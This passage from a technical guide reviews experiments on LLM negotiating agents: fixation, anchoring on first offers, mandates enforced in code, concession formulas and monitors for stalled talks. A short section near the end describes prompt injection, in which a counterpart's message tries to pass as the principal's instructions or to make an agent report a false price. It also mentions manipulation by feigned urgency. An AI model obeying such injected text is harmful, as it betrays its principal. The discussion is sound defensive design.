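Some pairs did badly because they had no shared history. In the changing-partner condition, Yao and colleagues reset one agent's context, its record of earlier rounds, before each new round. The share of rounds with the best joint plan fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with resets, perhaps because it more often used all its messages before deciding.

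Equal splits were another, fairly small cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%. Only 6.1% of all rounds had both an equal split and a suboptimal result. Equal splits may not even be a strong warning sign, because rounds with them missed the best joint plan about as often as rounds in general, counting overdraws.

Pairs also stuck to plans that had worked only moderately well. After an overdraw, they almost never repeated their purchases (0.6% of cases). But in games with fixed projects, they made exactly the same purchases again after 29.2% of the 339 rounds that ended with a positive but improvable result. After each round, the agents learned their own reward and the other's purchases, but not how much they could have earned together, so they could recognise a total failure but could easily mistake a mediocre result for a good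 one.

Finally, agents forgot or abandoned what they had agreed. In one game, an agent proposed taking two units of stone and eight of wood, leaving eight stone and two wood for its partner. The partner accepted. The first agent then recalculated its purchase without mentioning the agreement in its private reasoning, and asked for all ten units of wood. Both scored zero. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds and 7.4% of optimal ones. Its labels for this failure agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds. This failure is almost the opposite of fixation, so training an agent to change its mind more readily could make the problem worse.

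*When Plans Collide*, a workshop version of the study, groups the failures by stage. Agents may learn too little about each other, fail to form a joint plan, or form one and not carry it out. A developer who knows the stage at which agents failed can choose a remedy for it.

### Showing each agent the other's projects

If agents settle for poor plans because they don't know what the other side needs, telling them should help. Yao and colleagues tested this in 120 games between GPT-5 Mini and Qwen by revealing both agents' projects before the talks began. They chose this pair as the weakest mixed pair at a ratio of 0.5, although their results show that the pair of Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

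| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraws | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits with a suboptimal result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Equal splits nearly disappeared as a problem, probably because the agents could see how much they would lose by them. But repetition doubled. With the facts available from the start, the pairs agreed on a plan early and then kept it even when there was a better one. A developer who only provides more information may therefore replace one form of fixation with another.

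Instructions also had mixed effects. In 20 games between Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a ratio of 0.5, telling the agents to share their project details raised the share of rounds with the best joint plan from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about the other agent's goals lowered it to 16.3%.

### When memory preserves a poor allocation

The clearest evidence that memory can cause fixation comes from Qwen at a ratio of 1.0. After a round that the pair could have improved on, pairs with a stable partner repeated their allocation in 31 of 51 cases (60.8%). Pairs in which one side's context was reset did so in 5 of 24 (20.8%). These samples are small, and the rounds may not be fully independent because several may come from the same game.

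Part of the difference is also expected, because an agent without a record of the last round can repeat it only by chance or at its partner's suggestion. More tellingly, the pairs of Qwen models found the best joint plan in 50% of rounds with resets, compared with 38% without them. Forgetting seems to have made them negotiate again, and the new plan was often better.

Across all models and ratios, pairs repeated an allocation that could be improved in 40.7% of cases with a stable partner and 15.9% with resets. But memory also preserves good plans. The same Qwen pairs did worse with resets at ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, and GPT-5 Mini pairs did worse at every ratio. Resetting an agent's context makes sense only if a test has shown that the agent is repeating a poor plan.

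### Why mixed pairs often did better

At a ratio of 0.5, two of the three mixed pairs earned clearly more than either model did with a copy of itself, and the third matched what the better of its two models earned with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that pairing models with different habits helps when interests conflict. Two copies of a model are likely to react to a conflict in the same way, for example by both claiming the same resource, while different models may take on different roles.

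The overdraw figures support this explanation. An overdrawn round earns nothing, so dividing a pair's efficiency by its share of rounds without an overdraw gives its efficiency in those rounds. At a ratio of 0.5, this figure is between 88% and 93% for all six pairs. The mixed pairs overdrew less often but did not find noticeably better plans.

When interests are more compatible, the parties have less to conflict over, and a weak partner starts to lower the result. At a ratio of 1.0, GPT-5 Mini reached 94.0% with a copy of itself but 87.4% with Qwen. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only pair that, at every ratio, did better together than either model did with a copy of itself.

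### The pull of the first offer

Pairs sometimes kept the first plan that either agent had mentioned. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told the other how much to take, typically in its first message, before it could know what the other needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%. When the projects changed every round, following such a proposal exactly led to a suboptimal result more often than to the best one.

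First offers seem to matter for prices as well. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against themselves. The seller's limit was between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. The researchers expressed the opening and final prices as positions between the two limits. The rank correlation between these positions, which is 1 if a higher opening always goes with a higher final price, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The sellers also tended to open at multiples of five, especially 50, whatever the item had cost them.

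The second finding weakens the first. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every sale closes at 48. Both prices are then close to the buyer's limit when both limits are low and close to the seller's limit when both are high. The correlation would be strong even if the opening price did not influence the final price.

Changing the opening deliberately is better. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers of a camera opened at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer in a market also influenced the other side's opening offers, even though that side had no need to match it.

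When parties negotiate several terms, an opening price can also distract both of them from a better trade. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including the model, interior and warranty. The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed but only weakly on how much each side cared about price.

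Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and they soon identified these priorities correctly in their private reasoning. But when they made concessions, they often failed to ask for something valuable in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers who kept it. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. The deals were no closer to Pareto-optimal, and the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20% among agents who knew each other's priorities.

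Who proposes first does not always matter much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents in supply-chain bargaining realised 94.8% of the possible surplus when the buyer proposed first and 96.1% when the seller did. A developer should therefore measure the effect in the intended setting.

An agent that can choose between several sellers may fixate on the first proposal to arrive. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. In most tests they hardly ever chose the third. The stronger models did not favour businesses listed first in search results, so the order in which proposals arrived seems to have mattered more than the order of the search results.

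Newer studies also suggest that most models can compare the offers they are shown but are worse at continuing to search. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) showed 28 models hotel offers side by side, and only five small or older models nearly always took the first one listed. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 episodes on the hardest version. In each of these failures, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product although a better one was available.

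### A test for fixation

The tester first needs the best joint outcome for each case. Liu and colleagues give a formula for contracts that include a price and in which the value of each term does not depend on the others. The best joint outcome is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, plus, for each other term, the highest combined value that any option gives the two parties. In the house sale, that is $10,000 plus the $3,000 that an early handover adds, or $13,000. Any sale with a late handover scores 10/13, or 77%, whatever the price.

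If the negotiation has no price, or if its terms affect each other, the tester can list every possible deal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses a game with six parties and five issues that has only 720 possible deals, few enough for a computer to score them all.

The cases should include terms on which the parties want the same thing, terms on which they are opposed, and terms they can trade against each other. If the parties were opposed equally strongly on every term, an agent could do well by always meeting in the middle. The job negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) have this mixture of terms.

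For each deal, the tester records its share of the largest joint surplus, each party's part of it, and whether the deal is Pareto-optimal, because a single score can hide a problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest joint surplus in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both close to that maximum and reasonably balanced. The tester also needs to count failed talks and overdraws separately, because an agent that causes them has a different fault from one that settles too early.

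The same model should then solve each case alone, given both parties' values. If it fails, the developer has to improve its reasoning before working on how it negotiates. If it succeeds alone but fails in the negotiation, the tester can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time.

Each case should run twice, with a different agent speaking first each time. If the deal changes while the parties' values stay the same, the opening probably has too much influence. A more direct test is to use a scripted partner that opens with an acceptable but poor proposal in some runs and a good one in others, chosen at random.

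The tester should also pair the agent with a copy of itself, which can reveal collisions that a different model would avoid, and with a different model, which can reveal weaknesses that two copies share. The tester should run a series of rounds with the same partner twice, once with the agent's record of earlier rounds and once without. An agent that keeps a poor allocation only when it has the record is probably just repeating its earlier choice.

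After the agents have agreed, the tester can offer them a deal that is better for both. If an agent accepts, it can recognise a better deal but stopped searching too soon. If it refuses, it is fixated on its first plan, and showing it more options may not help.

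## Setting limits and offer rules that hold under pressure

A developer can prevent some of the failures that tests reveal before the agent starts negotiating. The agent needs a mandate that clearly states what it may agree to, and software that enforces the limits it must never break. It also needs sensible rules for making offers, because it can stay within its mandate and still miss a good deal by conceding too late or overpay by conceding too early.

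### The mandate

The buyer in the house sale might give an agent these instructions.

| Item | Instruction | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | Pay at most $235,000 with a late handover, or $239,000 with an early one | Hard |
| Outside alternative | Another house would leave the buyer $5,000 better off than buying nothing | Fact, which only the buyer may update |
| Terms open to trade | Price and handover date, nothing else | Hard |
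| Target | Aim for $228,000 or less | Soft |
| Deadline | Ten rounds | Hard |
| Authority | Make binding bids on one house at a time | Hard |

The reservation value is a single price only if price is the only term being negotiated. Early handover is worth $4,000 to this buyer. With a flat cap of $235,000, the agent would refuse a $236,000 deal that includes early handover, even though that deal would leave the buyer $3,000 better off than walking away.

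The outside alternative determines the limit and also affects how boldly the agent should bid. Suppose the house is worth $240,000 to the buyer and the agent has one bid left. A bid of $228,000 has a 50% chance of success, and a bid of $232,000 has a 90% chance. Without the other house, the expected gains are $6,000 and $7,200, so the higher bid is better. With the other house to fall back on, they are $8,500 and $7,700, so the lower, riskier bid is better. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) describes this effect and gives an algorithm for finding the best sequence of bids before a deadline. A principal who exaggerates the alternative will therefore get an agent that takes unreasonable risks.

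An agent's authority has to cover the offers it makes as well as those it accepts. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) assume that an offer commits the agent until the other side makes a counteroffer. Under such a rule, the other side can bind the principal by accepting, so an agent that bids on two houses at once may buy both. If the principal wants to approve the final contract, the agent's offers must state that they depend on this approval.

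### Why soft preferences need a label

An agent, or the code around it, can easily treat a target as a limit. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) simulated a freight broker, a firm that hires trucking companies to carry loads. For each load, the broker had a lowest price, a ceiling, and a target halfway between them. A formula raised the broker's offers towards the target, not the ceiling, and the broker accepted a trucking company's price only if it was no higher than the broker's own next offer. The broker therefore could not use the upper half of its price range unless a price update raised the target during the talks.

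One type of simulated trucking company, the hardliner, walked away if the broker had not covered 60% of the range by the eighth of ten rounds. Because the target was 50%, the broker could not reach 60% without a price update, however fast it conceded. Two of the five broker strategies closed no deals with hardliners. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to slow concessions, but the target seems to matter at least as much.

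They also tested a language model as the broker. They told it that the target was a good outcome and that paying more was acceptable as long as the price stayed below the ceiling. It reached a deal in 32.9% of its talks with hardliners, compared with 4.4% for the main formula on the same loads. The two brokers also differed in other ways, and the model's deals cost more on average.

A principal can make a soft preference clear by putting a price on it. If the instruction is "an early handover is worth up to $4,000" instead of "we would like an early handover", the agent has a limit on what it may give up in return.

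### Binding offers and free text

If an agent writes "we could perhaps manage $236,000", the seller may mistake this for an offer. Keeping offers separate from messages, as Bergemann and colleagues do, avoids this and lets software read every offer without interpreting prose.

Even a separate field for the price can be filled in wrongly if its meaning is unclear. In the supply-chain experiment of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the parties agreed on a quantity and a total payment. A check of all the contracts found four in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit instead of the total payment. For an order of 40 units at $45 each, that mistake would reduce the bill from $1,800 to $45. The field should state the unit, and the software should reject implausible values.

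*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared free conversation with structured offers for two models, with 30 trials per condition. Structured offers led to an agreement every time, while free conversation led to one in about 97% of trials for one model and 93% for the other. The gap had looked much larger before the researchers corrected errors in the software that detected agreements. Adding software that checked each message against the rules before the counterpart saw it made the outcomes less variable for both models.

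Free text is still worth keeping. When the supply-chain agents could exchange only numbers, their agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the largest possible joint surplus they captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%.

### Why the limit belongs in code

In the supply-chain experiment, nine models negotiated with copies of themselves under explicit instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The three weakest models still reached contracts that lost money for at least one side in 19.2% of their talks. The rate was 0.6% for the middle three and zero for the strongest three. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%.

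Most of these errors came from the buyer miscalculating. In 109 of 138 recorded errors, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. The seller only had to compare the payment with its production cost of $30 per unit, while the buyer had to estimate how many units it could sell at $60. Suppose a buyer is likely to sell about 40 units and considers a contract for 60 units at a total of $2,500. If it assumes it will sell all 60, it expects revenue of $3,600 and a profit of $1,100, but it will probably take in about $2,400 and lose about $100.

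A program can do this calculation reliably. It should check every offer before it goes out and every acceptance before it takes effect, and block anything below the reservation value. When it blocks a bid, it can ask the model for another or repeat the last valid one. It should not send the limit instead, because that would give away the whole surplus. It should also log each blocked bid, since it shows that the model would have broken its mandate.

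Even the strongest models need this check. They made no loss-making contracts when negotiating with copies of themselves. But when flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with one another, three of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. The rate is low, but a firm that negotiates thousands of contracts would meet such cases, and the check costs almost nothing.

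Nguyen and colleagues go further and use code to choose every price and a language model only to word the offers. The model doesn't need the reservation value for this, so the value can be withheld and the model cannot reveal it. Several sellers in the house-sale experiment by Shah and colleagues revealed theirs.

### Early and late conceders

A common rule for choosing prices makes the offer depend on how much time has passed. Faratin and colleagues introduced a family of such rules, and the simplest version is

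offer in round t = opening + (t/T)^(1/β) × (limit − opening)

where T is the last round. If β is 1, the agent concedes at a steady pace. If β is greater than 1, it makes most of its concessions early. If β is less than 1, it holds firm until shortly before the deadline, a style that researchers call Boulware. The following table applies the rule to a buyer who opens at $220,000 and has a limit of $235,000 and ten rounds.

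| Round | Early conceder (β = 3) | Late conceder (β = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $228,772 | $220,120 |
| 5 | $231,906 | $221,875 |
| 9 | $234,482 | $230,935 |

Under the usual acceptance rule, an agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. Suppose the early-conceding buyer meets a late-conceding seller who opens at $240,000 and will go no lower than $225,000. They agree in round eight at $233,300 or more, so the buyer gets less than $1,700 of the $10,000 surplus.

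Two late conceders divide the surplus more evenly, if they reach a deal. Suppose both use β = 0.1 and have an hour to negotiate. Their offers would meet after about 57 minutes and 40 seconds, but because replies take time, the last offers go out at minute 57. The buyer bids $228,981, the seller asks for $231,019, and the hour ends before either can answer, although each would have gained from accepting the other's price.

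One remedy is to set the deadline in the formula earlier than the real one. If both agents plan to reach their limits by minute 54, their offers meet after about 52 minutes, at the same price of about $230,000. Another remedy is a special rule for the last moments. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a tournament agent that lowers its demands sharply near the end if the opponent seems to be a late conceder. It doesn't do this for hardliners, because a failed deal hurts their tournament ranking more than its own. A firm shouldn't copy this treatment of hardliners, since it gains nothing from a supplier's loss.

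In simulations where a deal was always possible, Faratin and colleagues found that agents that conceded at a roughly steady pace earned more on average than late conceders, which they had expected to earn the most when there was plenty of time. Late conceders earned a lot from the deals they made, but they made significantly fewer deals than the others.

The best pace also depends on how much there is to gain. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the gap between the lowest price and the target, as a percentage of the lowest price. With a gap of 1%, β is 3 and the broker concedes early, because holding out could save little. With a gap of 10%, β is 0.3 and the broker holds firm.

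If the target changes during the talks, a recalculated offer can be worse for the counterpart than the previous one, which looks like bad faith. Suppose a broker moves steadily from $1,800 towards a target of $2,000 and has reached $1,900 after five of ten rounds. If the target then drops to $1,950, recalculating gives an offer of $1,890 for round six. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by continuing from the first point on the new schedule that is no lower than the last offer, so the next offer is $1,905. If the target drops below $1,900, the broker stays at $1,900.

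This rules out retractions, whereas the language model acting as broker retracted 2.64 offers per negotiation. But the method had the lowest agreement rate of the five strategies, 65.1%, compared with 72.3% for a fixed early conceder. It also suits only a soft target. If the principal's actual limit drops below a standing offer, the agent should withdraw the offer where the rules allow it, even though this may look bad.

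### Conceding only in return

A time-based rule concedes on a schedule regardless of what the counterpart does, so a counterpart that guesses the schedule can wait for the best offer. The MiCRO strategy avoids this by answering each new offer with the smallest possible concession. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) explains the original two-party version and extends it to more parties.

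The agent ranks all possible deals from best to worst for its principal. If it has not made more distinct proposals than its opponent, it proposes the next deal on the list. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier proposal. In the house sale with steps of $1,000, the buyer would bid $220,000, $221,000 and so on, while the seller came down from $240,000 at the same pace. If the seller stopped lowering the price, the buyer would stop raising its bid.

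The MiCRO negotiation strategy needs only a ranking of possible deals, not exact payoffs or a model of the opponent, yet it came second among 15 entrants in a 2023 competition for negotiating agents. It was intended as a benchmark for other strategies, not for practical use. When it reaches its limit, it repeats old proposals until time runs out, so a practical version would need a rule for walking away.

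With three parties, the agent has to decide whose proposals to count. If it keeps pace with the most active opponent, two such agents can keep conceding to each other while the third concedes nothing and gets an excellent deal. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues therefore compare the agent's count with that of the least active opponent. This prevents the exploitation but can cause a deadlock.

Suppose firms A, B and C must all agree on a delivery schedule. A and C have each proposed five different schedules, and B has proposed four. On its turn, A repeats an old proposal because it is ahead of B. B is ready to propose a fifth schedule because it is behind, but it prefers A's proposal and accepts it. C rejects A's proposal and repeats an old one of its own because it is also ahead of B. No one has proposed a new schedule, so the same thing can happen in every later round, with A and C waiting for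 B to propose one while B keeps accepting A's proposals.

The solution is to count every different schedule that an agent has proposed or accepted, because accepting a deal is as much of a concession as proposing it. B's acceptance then raises its count to five, so A and C can make new proposals. All three firms were willing to concede, so making them more generous would have been the wrong remedy. A developer who sees repeated offers should check the offer rules before assuming that the agents are unwilling to concede.

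### Opening high and still closing

Language models that choose their own prices also differ in how they concede. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 each played both roles against every model, including itself. The table covers the feasible cases and gives the share of the surplus in closed deals.

| Model | Buyer: surplus share | Buyer: deal rate | Seller: surplus share | Seller: deal rate |
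|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 led on both measures in both roles, although its lead in deal rate as a seller was tiny. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation value, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of the remaining distance to that value each round, more than any other seller. A seller with a reservation value of $100 would therefore ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

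Holding firm risks losing deals. As a seller, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly and won nearly as much of the surplus as o3, but it had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. An agent that opens high may therefore need to concede quickly afterwards.

Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer, conceding 67% of the remaining distance per round, and it had both the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. Fast concessions can easily explain the small share, but not obviously the missed deals, which Bergemann and colleagues link to the model's tendency to walk away. They calculated concession rates only from talks that ended in a valid deal, so the 67% does not describe how the model behaved in the other talks. Five models are also too few to show that copying o3's pattern would improve another agent.

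### What delay costs

An agent that opens with a high demand needs time to come down, and the delay may make the deal worth less. In the supply-chain experiment, agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Both agents knew how much value a deal lost for each side with every round of delay. At a loss of 10% per round, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. With losses of 10% to 60% per round, the pairs lost between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus to delay.

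These figures show what could happen if delay were expensive. A round between two models takes seconds, so delay would usually cost much less in practice, unless each round has to wait for a manager's approval.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends a cap on the number of rounds and a procedure for final offers in urgent cases. The cap shouldn't be too tight, because the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) and realised more of the possible surplus (98.9% compared with 91.0%). Telling the agent that delay has a cost also helps. When the instructions left this out, talks lasted 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4, and the deals were no better.

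The stated cost of delay also affected who got the better deal. Buyers received about 40% of the surplus when delay hurt them much more than it hurt sellers, and about 71% when it hurt sellers much more. An agent that reveals its principal's urgency may therefore weaken its position.

A principal can also tell the agent that delay costs more or less than it does. When the true cost of delay was low, all nine models, as sellers, did best on average when given the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the instructions exaggerated the cost. A developer therefore has to test this setting for each model and role.

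### Pressure and manipulation

A strong counterpart can push an agent past its limit without any special trick. In the tournament's infeasible cases, o3 as the buyer got losing deals from GPT-4.1 in 11.5% of talks and from Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, a total of 42 in 400 talks. Averaged over all five sellers, 5.0% of talks with o3 ended in a losing deal, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. This happened even though the sellers' instructions stated the limit, prohibited deals below it, and required a calculation before each decision. A check in code would have stopped all 42 deals.

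Counterparts can also mislead an agent about their situation. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which tactics such as feigned desperation raised a negotiator's payoff by 20%. In the supply-chain experiment, models sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was purely self-interested. An agent should therefore treat claims about fairness, urgency or rival bids as weak evidence, and no message from the counterpart should be able to change its mandate.

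A more direct attack is prompt injection, in which a message contains text that the model may mistake for an instruction from its principal. Such text cannot alter the formula in Nguyen and colleagues' pricing code, because the code never reads the counterpart's messages. But they did not test the design against real attacks, and some part of the system still has to extract the counterpart's price from its message. If a language model does this, an attacker could try to make it report a false price or an acceptance that never happened. Structured offers remove most of this risk.

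A fixed limit protects the principal only from deals worse than no deal. When Gemini-2.5-Flash bought from o3 in cases where a deal was feasible, nearly all the deals it closed were within its limit, but it kept only 11.6% of the surplus in them. To prevent such losses, a developer also has to control how the agent concedes, either with a formula or by testing it against tough counterparts. Language models may be too soft to serve as those counterparts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their scripted hardliner with a model instructed to behave like one, the broker's agreement rate rose from 4.4% to 52.9%.

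## Detecting failed talks while they are running

An agent that keeps to its limits and concedes sensibly can still fail to reach an agreement. A monitor is a program that checks the record of the talks after every round and raises an alarm when they seem likely to fail. It normally works for one principal, so it has access to that principal's limit and both sides' offers, but not the counterpart's limit.

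### Measuring the gap

Suppose a buyer can pay up to $90 for a machine part and the seller needs at least $80. They have ten rounds, and this is the record after six.

| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Gap | Reduction in the gap | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $100.00 | $40.00 | | |
| 2 | $66.00 | $94.00 | $28.00 | $12.00 | 30% |
| 3 | $70.00 | $90.00 | $20.00 | $8.00 | 29% |
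| 4 | $71.00 | $89.00 | $18.00 | $2.00 | 10% |
| 5 | $71.30 | $88.80 | $17.50 | $0.50 | 3% |
| 6 | $71.40 | $88.70 | $17.30 | $0.20 | 1% |

A rule that counts identical consecutive offers will miss talks that stall while both parties keep changing their prices. Tracking the gap between their offers is more informative. For example, two parties who would both benefit from any price between $80 and $90 are still $17.30 apart in round six. To meet by round ten, they would have to close $4.33 per round, but in the last round they closed $0.20. At that pace they would need another 87 rounds. The last reduction was also only 40% of the one before, and if that pattern continues, the gap will still be about $17.17 in round ten.

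Extrapolating from a straight line fitted to all six gaps hides the stall, because the large early concessions dominate the fit. The line falls by $4.20 per round and reaches zero just after round nine, so it predicts a deal in time. One of the bargaining programs in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of line to forecast the counterpart's next offer. Fitted to the seller's asks in this example, it gives $84.44 for round seven, although the seller has just come down by only ten cents.

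A monitor could raise an alarm when the gap shrinks by less than 5% in two consecutive rounds, which happens here after round six. But this rule would also cause false alarms. If both parties in the house sale concede late (β = 1/3), the gap shrinks by 1% in round two and 3% in round three, yet their offers cross in round nine. Late conceders take larger and larger steps, while the steps in the table get smaller. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm only if the reductions are also getting smaller.

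The number of rounds is a weaker signal of failure. In the theoretical benchmark of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, rational bargainers agree within two rounds whenever a deal would create a gain. Real agents often take longer and still succeed, so it is more useful to compare the length of a talk with that of the agent's own successful talks.

### Keeping track of the best offer

Besides detecting the stall, the buyer's monitor can check whether a deal is available. Since round four, the seller has been asking for less than the buyer's limit. If these asks are binding, the buyer can get the part for $88.70, which is $1.30 below its limit, whatever the seller's limit is. The buyer's agent may still bargain for a better price, but it should not walk away or let the time run out while this offer is open.

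The seller's monitor has no such proof. The best bid is $71.40, which is $8.60 below the seller's $80 limit, and nothing in the record shows that the buyer would ever pay that much. Both monitors receive the same offers, but only the buyer's can detect that ending the talks would be a mistake.

When the parties negotiate several terms, the latest offer may not be the best. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate contracts as customers and suppliers. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in both roles they often accepted a final proposal that was worse for them than one they had passed over earlier. About 15% of the deals left a party worse off than it would have been without a deal. A monitor should therefore calculate what each incoming offer is worth to the party it represents and keep a record of the best one, even if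 the counterpart would have to make that offer again.

The same calculation also detects breaches of the mandate. It takes several rounds to establish a stall, but a single bid of $91 is enough to raise an alarm, even if the software blocked the bid before it was sent.

### Offers that move without getting closer

Agents can make large moves in every round and still make no progress. In the traffic experiment in *Sharing the Road*, the agents for automated and human-driven vehicles each claimed a share of the road in every round. If the claims added up to 100% or less, each agent got its claim. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%, and after five rounds without agreement, a fallback rule divided the road in proportion to traffic density.

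One published negotiation between two agents with aggressive instructions went as follows.

| Round | Automated vehicles | Human-driven vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 115% |
| 2 | 80% | 35% | 115% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% | 115% |
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 115% |

A count of repeated offers would be zero for both agents. A monitor tracking only the first agent would record steady concessions, but the second agent raised its claim by the same amount each time. The gap between their positions stayed at 15 percentage points throughout, so an alarm based on the gap could have gone off after round three.

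An alarm in the last round would have been nearly useless, because no agreement could have made both sides better off than the fallback, which gave the automated vehicles 78% of the road and the human-driven ones 22%. The loss came from the delay, which reduced the value of each side's share by 34%. The human-driven side's final share was worth as much as 14.6% of the road in round one, slightly less than the 15% that the other side's opening claim had left for it. The human-driven side's agent moved second in every round and could have ended the talks each time by claiming what was left.

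The messages were also misleading. The agent for human-driven vehicles raised its claim from 35% to 40% and wrote, "We maintain our stance at 0.40." A monitor that relied on the wording would have recorded a firm position when the agent was retracting an earlier offer. Software can catch many such contradictions by comparing every figure in a message with the binding offers from the current and previous rounds.

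When both agents were aggressive and had background knowledge about traffic, 92 of 135 negotiations failed. They failed most often when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, reaching only one agreement in 15 attempts. When both agents had instructions to be fair, only one of 135 negotiations failed, but 36 of the 134 agreements left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. A monitor should therefore also report claims that add up to too little of the road.

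Background knowledge could make agreement less likely. When a fair agent represented the human-driven vehicles and an aggressive one represented the automated vehicles, they agreed 55% of the time with background knowledge and 70% without it. The fair agent used facts about human reaction times to justify larger claims. All these results come from one fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, so the rates may not apply to other agents.

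### Estimating whether a deal is possible

If no acceptable offer is on the table, the monitor has to estimate the counterpart's limit. This is easy if the counterpart always concedes the same share of the remaining distance to its limit. Any three consecutive offers p₁, p₂ and p₃ then give the answer:

limit = (p₁p₃ − p₂²) / (p₁ + p₃ − 2p₂)

In the earlier TERMS-Bench example, the seller who opened at $90 would next ask for $72.27 and then $59.86. The formula correctly gives a limit of $30.90.

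The same formula fails for the machine part. From the buyer's last three bids, $71.00, $71.30 and $71.40, the seller's monitor would calculate a limit of $71.45 and report that no deal is possible. But the buyer can pay $90. The bids are approaching the price at which the buyer has decided to hold firm, which is well below the buyer's limit. A buyer who could not pay more than $71.45 might make the same bids.

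A firm buyer and a buyer who cannot pay enough can make the same offers, so the offers help tell them apart only if one kind of buyer makes them more often. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $80, and its records show that 70% of buyers can pay that much. Bids level off below $72 for 10% of these buyers and for half of the other 30%. Out of 100 buyers, the bids of 22 would then level off below $72, and seven of those buyers could pay $80, so the chance that a deal is possible is 7/22, or 32%. If bids levelled off equally often in both groups, the chance would stay at 70%.

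The problem is worst when the limits are close together, and talking longer may not solve it. In every round, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed the same or grew over ten rounds, and stance contributed the most to it. Asking the negotiating model whether a deal is still possible is therefore unlikely to work well. Outside information, such as what the counterpart has paid before or what the product costs to make, may help more than another round of similar offers.

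### Technical failures that look like refusals

Some talks end because an agent's reply never arrives or breaks the required format. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues held a tournament in which shippers and carriers negotiated freight prices, with up to six turns per side. Nine language models took part, all running on a single workstation. Each had 90 seconds to reply and two more attempts if a reply failed. An illegal move ended a negotiation, just as an explicit rejection would.

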